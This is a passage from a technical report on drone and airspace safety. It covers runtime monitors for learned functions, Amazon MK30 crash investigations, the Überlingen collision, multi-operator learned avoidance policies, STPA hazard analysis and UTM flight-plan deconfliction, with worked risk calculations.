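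They trained the network on 10,093 images and checked it on another 1,261. The version used for the monitoring test was typically off by 0.8 pixels on the second set. They then simulated a serious mistake by misplacing the far end of the runway by 184 metres. The mismatch clearly separated these cases from the normal ones, but they tested only this one artificial fault, on stored images and not in flight. The method also fails if the corners are all wrong in a consistent way. If the network outlined a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners would fit and the aircraft would line up with the wrong runway. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. A drone could use it to land on its own depot pad, but not in a customer's garden, which has no surveyed corners.

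The safety nets that Christensen and colleagues built, described earlier, avoid the detection problem by finding every error in advance and storing a correction for each.

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points that the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Approximate number of stored corrections | 7,500 | 800,000 |
| Size of networks and corrections together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

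Both would fit in the memory of current avionics, while the table the networks replace would need at least 4 GiB. In the vertical system, the corrections take up more than 99% of the space.

The guarantee holds only at the grid points. In flight, the software rounds each situation to the nearest one. The horizontal grid has 41 bearings, or one every nine degrees if they are evenly spaced, so rounding could shift an aircraft 5,000 feet away sideways by up to about 390 feet. That is a large error, since a near collision means coming within 500 feet. Christensen and colleagues also fixed both aircraft at 200 feet per second and used simplified versions of the real systems. A full-specification horizontal table would have roughly 10,000 times as many points per network. They timed the software on a workstation, not on avionics, and did not simulate encounters, so there is no risk ratio. The corrections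 also do not protect against bad inputs. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the software returns the correct advice for that distance, which may be wrong for the actual one.

*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) studies drones that search for missing people. When a drone photographs a possible clue, such as a red mitten, a language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation judges whether it is relevant and proposes where to search next. A geofence would accept any proposal inside the search area, even a poor one, so the researchers added a check that uses no language model. It calculates how far the person could have walked since the last sighting, given the terrain, and which paths they would probably have followed. It then approves the proposal, refers it to a human or rejects it. A separate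 cost check limits expensive searches.

The researchers wrote ten search scenarios, half of them loosely based on real incidents, and varied the clues and the time elapsed. The paper reports 350 tests in one place and 360 in another.

| Where the clue lay | Approved | Sent to a human | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the likely search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from the last sighting | 26% | 30% | 44% |

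The check was clearly stricter with remote clues. The researchers did not measure how many rejected proposals were bad or how many approved ones were good, so the figures do not show whether its decisions were correct. The study included no flights and no comparison with a model that reviews its own plans. The language model took about 12 seconds per clue, which is acceptable for planning a search but far too slow for avoiding a helicopter.

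The table comes from a version of the check that ignored the clue. In a second version, the check raised the probability of the area around any clue that the language model had judged relevant, and approvals went up for near and remote clues alike. That makes sense if the clue is real, but if the language model has mistaken somebody else's mitten for the child's, the check repeats the mistake and becomes more likely to approve the search. The model rejected all ten irrelevant clues in the tests, but with so few clues, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%.

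### Acting in time

A monitor can detect a hazard and still be too late, as in the windy example above. The problem is worse with obstacles than with boundaries because an obstacle, unlike a boundary, may not be on the map. If the drone needs 60 metres to stop and its cameras first pick out a crane's open steelwork at 40 metres, no switching rule can stop it in time. The developer has to limit the drone's speed so that its stopping distance is shorter than its detection distance.

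Acting earlier and more often adds its own risk, since a fallback is rarely risk-free. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 flight hours and the fallback is an immediate landing. A fleet flying 1,500 hours a day would make 15 unnecessary landings a day at unprepared sites. If one in 10,000 of those landings hurt someone, the safeguard would cause an injury about every two years.

### A fallback for every state it may inherit

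Engineers tend to design a fallback for a typical emergency, but the drone may not be in a typical state when the fallback starts. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, recorded an example from Cambridgeshire in October 2024. A drone's low-battery routine, which begins with a climb to 15 metres, started just as the pilot was landing. The pilot saw the drone climb without a command and cut the motors, and it fell from about 6 metres. Climbing first is sensible for a drone that is low over trees with a weak battery, but not for one that is already touching down.

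Amazon calls its fallback a safe contingent landing. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the MK30 changes from forward to vertical flight and uses its perception system to find a clear place to land. This worked in Waco, where the drone landed itself after clipping a cable. But Amazon trained that perception system with machine learning, so the fallback depends partly on the kind of function that runtime assurance is supposed to guard against. In F3269's terms, it isn't a simple verified fallback unless something else checks the landing spot.

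On 21 February 2025 Amazon tested this landing at its range in Pendleton, Oregon, during the drone's climb away from a delivery. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered there. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended, hit the cart and came to a stop on the ground. It then made an unplanned takeoff, started to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Amazon reported no earlier mechanical fault. The NTSB did not establish publicly whether the cameras had detected the cart or why the drone took off again.

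This was a deliberately difficult test on a closed range, the right place to find such a problem, but it is still a clear counterexample. Descending was a safe response to the drone above only if the ground below was clear, and a monitor that checks one hazard at a time would not have combined the two. Hovering or moving sideways might have been better, though each is dangerous in other situations. A parachute needs height to open, so it would do little for a drone 13 feet above a garden. Fallbacks can also conflict when many drones start them at once.

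### One fault that defeats both

The most damaging objection is that the monitor may rely on the same information as the function it checks. Suppose a learned detector finds obstacles in a camera picture, and a monitor checks that the drone stays at least its stopping distance from every detected obstacle. If low sun hides a cable from the camera, the detector finds no obstacle, so the monitor has nothing to check against. Proving the monitor's code correct would not prevent this failure. Only a separate source of information would help, such as radar or a surveyed map of cables.

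Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article, describes how two MK30s crashed at Pendleton on 16 December 2024. The first had dropped its package and was returning to its landing pad when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet. Free fall from 217 feet takes about four seconds, so a remote supervisor had no realistic chance to intervene.

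The NTSB gave the probable cause of one of the crashes as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of engine power, according to RecallCheck's copy of the record, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The NTSB also told the New York Post that the drones had wrongly determined that they had landed, DroneDJ (2025) reports. Cutting the motors is correct after a landing, so the shutdown software seems to have worked as its designers intended, but with a false input.

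The evidence that rain contributed is much weaker than the evidence against the software update. Bloomberg reported light rain and, citing NTSB documents, that the update had made the lidar sensors, which measure height with laser pulses, more prone to errors in rain. FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The copied record lists visual flying conditions, which describe visibility and cloud and do not rule out a shower. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the faulty software was a learned function.

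Three people familiar with the drones told Bloomberg that squat switches, which the MK30 lacked, might have prevented the crashes. These switches are metal prongs that the ground pushes in on landing. The earlier MK27 had two of them and a lidar sensor, and one of the three people said that it registered a landing only if at least two of these three sensors indicated one. At 217 feet, both prongs would have been out, so a false reading from the lidar alone would not have registered as a landing.

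Suppose, for illustration, that the lidar falsely signals a landing on one flight in 10,000 and each switch sticks on one flight in 1,000, all independently. The chance that at least two are wrong together, making the vote wrong, is about 1.2 in a million, roughly 80 times lower than the chance that the lidar alone is wrong. Three lidars running the same faulty software would not give this benefit, because all three could falsely signal a landing at once. The switches could also fail together, for example if mud jams both.

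Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading. A spokesperson said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident, that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors. Amazon may be right about overall safety, because the switches were only one part of the older drone and could themselves fail. But if the account of the voting rule is accurate, a false lidar reading alone probably could not have shut down an MK27.

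The crashes followed a software update, the situation Simplex was designed for. But a backup controller would not have helped if it had received the same false altitude, or if the shutdown command had reached the motors regardless of which controller was in charge. To catch this fault, a monitor would have needed a different measurement of height, such as one from air pressure or GPS, and the ability to block the shutdown.

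A shared fault can also arise through the command to switch off. The AAIB investigated a Phoenix Wings Orca, a winged drone that crashed near a hospital in Coventry during preparations for BVLOS flights. A second pilot was present as a safeguard, but that pilot's controller was still set to "disarm" when the drone took off. Because of a software bug, the drone lost motor power when it came within range of the controller. The wing stalled and the drone fell from 60 metres. The safety pilot and the emergency parachute were meant to be two extra layers of protection, but one wrongly set switch on the safety pilot's controller led to the crash and disabled the parachute.

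After the Pendleton crashes, Amazon changed the MK30's altitude sensing, and the FAA approved the changes on 12 March 2025. Amazon had also found that dust near Phoenix could, in extremely rare cases, cause inaccurate altitude readings. It told Bloomberg that the drone now uses several sensor inputs, so a wrong lidar reading can no longer cause an accident, but declined to describe how the system works. Outsiders cannot judge whether rain, dust or the next software update could affect all the inputs at once without knowing what the others are.

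## Systems of systems: why approved parts may not make a safe whole

Two drones from different companies could each have a reliable detector, a low risk ratio and a working backup, and still collide if nobody had tested them together. A manufacturer can check how the parts of its own product work together, but no single company builds all the systems that operate in shared airspace.

Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, sets two tests for a system of systems. Its parts must be able to do useful work separately, and their owners must actually run them for their own purposes while they belong to the whole. An airliner is complex but fails both tests, because its engines cannot carry passengers on their own and one airline runs the entire aircraft. Low-altitude airspace passes both. If Amazon stopped flying, police helicopters and Zipline's drones would carry on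 as before.

IEEE's summary *Systems Of Systems* lists five characteristics: the same two, plus evolutionary development, geographic spread and emergent behaviour. Evolutionary development means that parts join, leave and change, so the whole never reaches a final design. Maier deliberately left out geographic spread. An air defence network counts as a system of systems even if all its units are on one ship, provided they keep some independent command. By the same reasoning, two companies' drones over one street form a system of systems, but Amazon's depots do not, even though they are hundreds of miles apart.

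A system's emergent behaviour is what it does that none of its parts does alone. It can be useful, as in orderly traffic, or harmful. For example, Maier notes that the Internet's decentralised protocols were prone to network-wide collapse until engineers chose their settings carefully.

### Who can give orders

Maier divides systems of systems into directed, collaborative and virtual types, according to who has authority. Later writers added a fourth type, acknowledged.

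| Type | Authority | Low-altitude example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for set purposes | Airspace around a busy airport, where controllers' instructions bind pilots |
| Acknowledged | The members recognise common objectives, but the centre has limited authority | The FAA and the drone operators it approves |
| Collaborative | Members cooperate more or less voluntarily | Companies that agree to exchange flight plans |
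| Virtual | There is no central authority or agreed purpose | A delivery drone, a glider without a transmitter and a crane that went up that morning |

US low-altitude airspace as a whole best fits the acknowledged type. The FAA has more power than a collaborative body because it sets rules and can refuse approvals. But it does not fly the drones or write their software, and its drone approvals do not cover cranes or garden cables.

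Maier warns that people who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one have less control than they believe, and may count on cooperation that doesn't reliably happen. A drone company would make this mistake if its safety argument relied on every other operator following its filed plan.

### The step from parts to whole

The tempting argument runs as follows:

1. A regulator has found each part safe under stated assumptions.
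2. Those assumptions hold when the parts operate together.
3. The whole can cause harm only if a part fails.
4. The parts stay as they were when the regulator examined them.
5. Therefore the whole is safe.

For an airliner, one manufacturer can make these premises nearly true by controlling the design, testing the complete aircraft and limiting later changes. In shared airspace, the regulator's findings may all be correct and the conclusion that the whole system is safe can still be false, because owners make different assumptions about one another, working parts can combine to cause an accident, and companies change their parts on separate schedules.

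*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of American workshops, concludes that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the environment and the assumptions behind the reasoning. For a drone, that context includes other companies' drones, so one company's update can weaken another's assurance evidence even if the other has changed nothing.

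### Two drones that both climb

In an invented case, two delivery drones approach head-on at the same height, each at 73 miles an hour, so the gap closes at about 214 feet per second. Each detects the other at 2,000 feet, takes two seconds to react and then climbs at 15 feet per second. Because both climb at the same rate, they stay level with each other and meet about 9.3 seconds after detection, having climbed for 7.3 seconds.

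If only one drone climbs, it passes 110 feet above the other, far outside the 15-foot vertical limit for a near collision between small drones. If both climb, they collide 110 feet higher up. For this encounter, each drone would have a risk ratio of 0 in its own company's tests, but 1 when it meets the other drone. If each drone chose up or down at random, both would still go the same way half the time.

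Each company has correctly shown that its drone avoids the other company's drone if that drone flies straight. Although nothing has failed, neither claim applies, because neither drone flies straight.

Tests of collision avoidance often use other aircraft that do not respond to the drone. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) evaluates avoidance policies on 10,000 pairs of simulated encounters between an MK30 drone and helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft, ultralights or hot-air balloons. The simulated drone uses the same control laws as the real one. The two encounters in each pair differ only in the drone's avoidance policy, so the other aircraft does not react to what the drone does. This is a sensible way to measure how well a drone avoids a balloon, but it cannot show what happens when two drones try to avoid each other.

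Musavi describes an earlier avoidance algorithm whose simulations and flight tests also assumed an intruder that kept to its path. Musavi's own simulations use level-k reasoning, an idea from game theory. A level-0 player ignores what others might do, and a level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player. Two drones tuned against passive traffic are both level-1 players, so neither is tuned for an opponent that reacts to it.

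Airliners avoid the problem because their TCAS units coordinate, so that one crew gets advice to climb and the other to descend. Drones could exchange similar messages or follow a common rule, such as always turning right.

### Many drones, one fallback

At its limit of 1,000 flights a day, one of Amazon's Detroit depots would have about 21 drones in the air at once, assuming 15 minutes per flight and a 12-hour day. Suppose all of them need a data feed from a traffic service, the feed stops, and each drone's fallback is to fly home and land.

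If 21 drones arrive together at a depot with two free pads, and each landing occupies a pad for a minute, the last drone lands after about 11 minutes. If each has five minutes of spare battery, ten land in time and 11 must land elsewhere. A test of one drone returning to an empty pad would not have revealed this problem.

One operator could prevent this by giving its drones different holding heights and landing sites, but separate operators might unknowingly choose the same empty car park. Engineers can also train vehicles to cope with losing central help. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) simulates eight air-taxi routes merging into one corridor to San Francisco, with each vehicle deciding for itself. Its method had the smallest share of near collisions of the methods compared, but a company would have to prepare its fleet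 in advance.

### Überlingen: two safeguards, opposite instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo jet carrying two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both, along with a late arrival on another frequency at the next desk. This account comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigator.

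| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear it |
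| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had already started to descend when TCAS advised them to climb. A copilot pointed this out, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS advice.

BFU found no evidence that TCAS malfunctioned on either aircraft. TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Either safeguard would probably have worked alone, but one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

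Changes on the ground had removed other safeguards. Work on the Zurich radar system had disabled a visual warning that would have alerted the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. Technicians had also switched off the main telephone system, and nobody had told the neighbouring control centres. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict more than two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone. BFU also blamed the Zurich management for tolerating the practice of leaving one controller on duty at night.

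Instructions about TCAS were inconsistent as well. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. BFU called the wider rules incomplete and partly contradictory. In a letter to governments that August, ICAO (2002) pointed out that its 1997 training guidance already told pilots to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicted with it.

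An earlier warning came in January 2001, when two large airliners nearly collided over Japan after a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS and a crew manoeuvred against the TCAS advice. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) dates the report on that event to 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

ICAO then strengthened its operating procedures. Under the amended text, pilots must follow the advisory "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory.

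The software needed changing too. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), version 7.0 would not reverse its advice while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, even if one crew was ignoring it. This contributed to both accidents. Version 7.1 detects the situation and reverses the advice to the crew that is complying. At Überlingen, it would have advised the Boeing to climb.

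Engineers proposed the correction in 2004, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), but aircraft in European airspace had until December 2015 to install it. FlightGlobal reported an estimate that Europe faced a risk equivalent to one mid-air collision every three years without the correction, and possibly as low as one every 12 years with it.

### Learned policies that meet

At Überlingen, investigators could at least read the TCAS logic and the manuals. Avoidance policies that drones learn by trial and error are harder to inspect, and companies would probably keep theirs private.

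*Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated two companies with ten drones each over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. The drones flew fixed routes with two merging points and one intersection, and could only speed up, slow down or hold their speed. Each company trained its own policy. The researchers trained the policies for 2,500 runs with each of five random seeds, then evaluated them over 300 runs. They counted a near collision whenever two drones came within 100 metres of each other.

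In one set of tests, the first fleet had faster drones with longer-range sensing. In the other, both fleets had these stronger drones.

| Policies of the two fleets | Near collisions per run, different drones | Near collisions per run, identical drones |
|---|---|---|
| Both rule-based | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both learned | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| One learned, one rule-based | 0.006 | 0.14 |

Two learned policies did better than two rule-based ones, so learned behaviour does not in itself make shared airspace more dangerous. A learned policy did best alongside a rule-based one, perhaps because the rule-based fleet did not change during training and was easier to adapt to. That combination also had more than 20 times as many near collisions with identical drones as with different ones. The same training method can therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on what else is flying.

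When the companies used different drones and two learned policies, about three-quarters of the remaining near collisions involved drones from different companies. The share was about a third for two rule-based fleets on the same routes. The learned policies coordinated well within each company but less well between companies.

The simulation made the task easier by giving every drone accurate positions and speeds for the others nearby. More importantly, the two policies had trained in the same airspace and adapted to each other. Sharifi and colleagues did not test policies that had not trained together, as would happen in practice whenever one company released an update.

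### Hazard analysis for interactions

A traditional fault tree starts with an accident and works back through the component failures that could cause it. For a near collision between drones, the tree would include a dead receiver, a frozen computer and a broken motor. An analyst could add the case where two working drones both climb at the same time, but the method does little to prompt this.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) focuses on unsafe interactions between components, as *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) explains. Analysts first decide which losses and hazards to prevent. They then draw a diagram of what controls what, including the feedback each controller receives. Next, they look for commands that could be unsafe and work out what could cause each one. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reproduces the four ways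 a command can be unsafe, which are applied here to a drone's command to climb.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The drone stays level in front of a helicopter |
| The controller gives it and causes a hazard | Both drones climb |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The drone climbs after the other aircraft has already climbed |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The drone levels off before it has cleared the other aircraft |

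Analysts also examine each controller's process model, meaning the information it uses about what it controls. In the two-drone case, each drone's process model represents the other drone as flying straight. At Überlingen, the human controller did not know what TCAS had advised, and no automatic link sent him that information. BFU recommended developing one.

*Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (2023) applies STPA's steps to an autonomous drone. It treats the physical drone, its software controller and its navigation system as the major components, and sets safety limits where the drone interacts with anything outside it. This kind of analysis can find commands that would break those limits and the circumstances in which they might arise. But an analysis that covers only one aircraft treats another company's drone as part of the surroundings.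 To find out why both drones would climb, analysts need to include both drones' decision-making in the same diagram, which requires information from both companies.

STPA can also identify more unsafe commands than a team can easily handle. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) proposes a way to rank them, with electric air taxis as a case study. The method does not estimate how often a hazard will occur, so a regulator would still need simulations and operating data.

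### What common standards can still do

Aviation has managed systems of systems for decades. Airlines, airports and national control centres have different owners but share airspace under common procedures. Interaction can improve safety. The collision-avoidance system TCAS, for example, protects two aircraft much better when both carry it and their pilots follow its instructions. TCAS versions 7.0 and 7.1 are compatible, so airlines could upgrade at different times.

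This is good evidence that separate ownership does not prevent safe operation. But TCAS relies on shared logic that changes slowly, and Europe required version 7.0 from 2000 and 7.1 only from 2015. Drone companies can write their own avoidance software and change it much faster. Amazon had FAA approval for its new altitude sensing less than three months after the Pendleton crashes of December 2024.

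Fast updates can correct flaws sooner. The TCAS reversal flaw remained in service for years after engineers had proposed a correction. But fast updates also create more combinations to check. If five companies each update their policy monthly, each update creates four new pairings, for a total of 240 a year. At 300 simulated runs per pairing, that is 72,000 runs, which is manageable. It would be harder to persuade companies to let somebody else run their private policies, and to show that the simulated drones behave like the real ones. Tests of pairs would also miss problems that arise only among three or more drones.

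Standardising only the behaviour that other operators depend on could reduce this work. Maier's example is the MPEG video standard, which specifies how to decompress a video stream but leaves compression to competing firms. A drone standard could similarly fix which way each aircraft turns in a head-on encounter and what message it sends, but let companies keep their own detectors. A simple verified monitor could then stop a learned policy from turning the aircraft the wrong way, and an update would be less likely to change behaviour that other fleets expect.

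The rule would still depend on both drones detecting the encounter and classifying it the same way. It would also need an order of priority for when the supervisor, the traffic service and the avoidance software disagree. In the Überlingen collision, the TCAS units coordinated their advice correctly, but one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the air traffic controller.

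## How drone traffic management divides the task of keeping aircraft apart

At Überlingen, two safeguards gave opposite instructions within seconds of each other. Drone traffic management makes this less likely by having each safeguard act at a different time. Companies compare flight plans before take-off, software then checks that each drone keeps to its plan, and detect-and-avoid systems respond to any aircraft that still comes close. Air traffic control mostly decides which airspace drones may enter and when.

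### Four layers

Strategic deconfliction, the comparison of flight plans, follows ASTM International's standard F3548, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). Under the standard, a flight plan is a set of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. Two plans conflict if a block from one shares even a single point with a block from the other while their times overlap.

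The standard covers only drones whose operators take part. It does not cover last-minute avoidance, and it covers a crewed aircraft only if somebody has reserved a block of airspace for that flight. Within those limits, ASTM International estimates that strategic deconfliction makes mid-air collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate depends mainly on how many drones take part and how often drones deviate from their planned flights.

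Participation has to be very high, because deconfliction protects a pair of drones only if both take part. If 90% of drones take part, both drones in a random pair do so 81% of the time. The other 19% of pairs are unprotected, so the risk falls by a factor of about five at most. Even if deconfliction never fails, reducing the risk by a factor of 100 requires about 99.5% participation, and a factor of 1,000 requires about 99.95%.

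F3548 has two ways to check that drones keep to their plans. In aggregate monitoring, a provider checks whether an operator's drones stayed inside their planned blocks for at least 95% of their recent flight time. In live monitoring, a provider detects that a drone has left its plan and tells other providers where it may go. Only live monitoring can help prevent a collision in the next half-minute, but the services the FAA has been evaluating did not include it. The FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024), the checklist for its near-term approval process, requires aggregate monitoring and marks a requirement tied to live monitoring as not applicable.

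Detect and avoid handles aircraft that the flight plans missed, and developers measure its performance by its risk ratio. Under the proposed US rules, only drones near busier airports or over densely populated areas would have to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their positions, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). ASTM's avoidance standard covers avoiding only crewed aircraft, so two delivery drones from different companies may have no tested protection from each other beyond their flight plans.

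The link to air traffic control is looser. F3548 does not replace the advance permission that US operators need near airports. An authorised body can publish a constraint, which is a block of airspace and time where flights are restricted or operators are warned about something, such as a helicopter landing. The provider passes the constraint on to the operator, who must obey any restriction. In the European Union, controllers can also temporarily reshape the airspace set aside for drones to keep them apart from crewed aircraft.

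### One conflict between two providers

Suppose a pharmacy and a grocer both deliver by drone across the same park, and the pharmacy uses a traffic-management provider called North while the grocer uses one called South.

1. The pharmacy wants to cross the park between 2:02 and 2:04 p.m., at 150 to 250 feet. North checks the discovery and synchronization service, an index that all the region's providers share, and finds no other plans there.
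2. North records in the index that it holds a plan for roughly that area. The index issues a version number, but the plan itself stays with North.
3. The grocer wants to cross between 2:03 and 2:05, at 200 feet. South checks the index, finds North's contact details and asks North for the plan.
4. South compares the two plans. The blocks share space and their times overlap for a minute, so the plans conflict.
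5. The flights have equal priority, and the US system does not allow such plans to overlap. The pharmacy filed first, so its plan stands.
6. South delays the grocer's crossing by two minutes. It could also have changed the height or gone around the park.
7. South files the new plan together with the version number of North's plan. If the pharmacy had changed its plan in the meantime, that number would be out of date, and South would have to check again.

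Step 7 stops two providers from approving overlapping plans on the basis of old information.

If the second drone is carrying a defibrillator and the regulator gives emergency flights priority, South could file its plan even though it overlaps the pharmacy's. North would have to warn the pharmacy within a set time in at least 95% of cases, and the pharmacy would have to replan. F3548 leaves regulators to decide who has priority. According to Smith's *FAA Part 146*, American companies have already shown that urgent public safety flights can take precedence automatically.

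### Plans that do not overlap can still be too close

A drone that meets the 95% requirement can spend 45 seconds of a 15-minute flight outside its plan. If another drone's block begins one foot away, the two plans comply with F3548 but leave almost no margin.

To measure how much this matters, Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, modelled pairs of plans that were active for the same 60 seconds. They assumed that each drone's position followed a bell curve, with a 95% chance that the drone was inside its plan. The table gives the collision risk they calculated for each pair.

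| Layout of the two plans | Gap between them | Risk, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel, side by side | None | 210 |
| Parallel, side by side | 100 feet | 0.057 |
| At an acute angle | None | 3.2 |
| At an acute angle | 500 feet | 0.75 |

A 100-foot gap cut the risk by a factor of about 3,700 for the parallel plans, while a 500-foot gap cut it by a factor of only about four for the angled plans. A provider that tested its service only on angled plans would miss the worst case.

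The figures are more useful for comparing layouts than for forecasting accidents, because F3548 does not specify how far drones stray when they leave their plans, and a diversion around a crane may not fit a bell curve. Still, the results are good evidence that a ban on overlap does not by itself meet a safety target. Xue and colleagues propose replacing the ban with a requirement to keep the distance needed to meet the target.

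Wider gaps leave room for fewer flights, and Xue and colleagues accept that their method suits only light traffic. Smith reports a concern, raised at an industry meeting, that operators may also make their blocks larger than necessary to avoid alerts about tiny deviations. In the model, larger blocks needed a wider gap to keep the same risk, so this padding would use more airspace for both the blocks and the gaps between them.

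### Forty plans at once

The exchange between North and South takes longer when many plans change at once. Jessen (2025) simulated this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*. In the simulation, two providers share a city's airspace and have 40 future flights planned between them. A new constraint, perhaps for a VIP visit, forces all 40 to replan. Meanwhile, a drone already in the air can no longer keep to its plan, for example because of strong winds. It has 60 seconds to get a new plan approved, or it must declare a contingency and may have to end its flight early.

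When the 40 new plans arrived within 30 seconds, 19 in 20 conflict checks finished in just under 30 seconds or less, and the rest took longer. A check of nearly 30 seconds used about half the airborne drone's time, and a new route still had to be calculated, accepted and sent to the drone. Jessen found that with a heavier burst of plans, replanning in flight no longer fits into the time allowed.

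The delay comes from the version numbers that keep plans consistent. If another provider files a nearby plan while a check is running, the check has to start again. The simulation allowed five attempts per plan. If nearby plans changed at random about once a second and each check took a second, a check would have a 37% chance of finishing undisturbed, and about one plan in ten would fail all five attempts. With one change every ten seconds, fewer than one plan in 100,000 would fail.

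The result also depended on network speed. One of the first provider's flights was always rejected under normal conditions, but it became more likely to be accepted as Jessen slowed the second provider's connection to the index. A company could therefore gain access to airspace by moving its servers closer to the index. F3548 has no fairness requirement yet, but it requires providers to log data that could support one.

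Jessen suggests that the system needs a way to coordinate or prioritise urgent requests. That seems right for drones already in the air, but a flight still on the ground can wait. The exact times are less reliable because the whole system ran on a single computer and the study covered one scenario with two providers. The software only checked for overlaps and did not reroute flights or negotiate. The experiment left out the drones' avoidance systems, so it does not show whether a late plan would lead to a near collision. Jessen planned to validate the results in later work.

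### Shared flying around Dallas

Commercial traffic has been much lighter than in the simulation. The FAA first authorised several commercial drone operators to share airspace in the Dallas area, where Zipline and Wing exchange planned routes. Flytrex and Wing followed in May 2025 and said in a statement on Business Wire that no two US delivery services had previously used such a system in daily operations.

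*Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) summarises results that Flytrex has since published. Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 flights in overlapping airspace over the suburbs of Little Elm and Wylie in January and February 2026. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days and reported no conflicts. In Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's area. Seventeen providers and operators were taking part in the FAA's wider evaluation.

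This shows that competing companies can run the exchange every day, which field trials could not show. It is weaker evidence about collisions, because the software rejects plans that overlap, so a record of no overlapping plans mainly shows that the software worked as designed. The published figures do not include how often drones strayed from their plans or how close they came to each other.

The traffic was also light, at about 260 flights a day across both suburbs, or one every 2.3 minutes over ten hours. In the simulation, a new plan arrived every 0.75 seconds, nearly 200 times as often. A sudden closure of airspace over Dallas could cause a similar but smaller burst of new plans, since it would affect every planned flight at once.

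In Europe, Regulation 2021/664 has applied since January 2023, but the drone traffic services it governs, known as U-space, operate only where a member state has designated airspace for them. The spread of U-space therefore depends on national decisions, and a certified provider could have no airspace to operate in.

### When two layers fail together

One fault can cause several traffic-management layers to fail, just as it can cause both a learned function and its monitor to fail. Suppose strategic deconfliction and detect-and-avoid each miss 10% of conflicts. If their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of conflicts get past both.

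Now suppose that one shared cause disables both layers 5% of the time. During that 5%, they miss everything. In the other 95%, they miss 1%, so the total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

or about 6%. This is six times the independent figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Change to the system | Conflicts missed |
|---|---|
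| None | 6.0% |
| Halve the miss rate of each layer | 5.2% |
| Add a third layer with a 10% miss rate and the same shared cause | 5.1% |
| Reduce the shared cause from 5% to 1% | 2.0% |
| Add a third layer with a 10% miss rate that the shared cause does not affect | 0.6% |

A company that spent its whole budget on better detectors could therefore achieve much less than one that added a separate source of information.

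Satellite navigation is the most obvious shared cause of failure. If a drone's receiver gives a false position, the drone can fly outside its plan while reporting that it is inside. Live monitoring compares the reported position with the plan, so it does not detect the deviation. Detect and avoid may compare the same false position with a helicopter's ADS-B broadcast and calculate the wrong distance. A camera would still give the helicopter's true direction, so it could be the unaffected third layer.

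| Shared cause | What it could affect |
|---|---|
| Mobile network failure | New plans, constraints, live monitoring, the supervisor's screen and any radar data sent from the ground |
| Wrong map | The planned route and the landing site chosen for an emergency |
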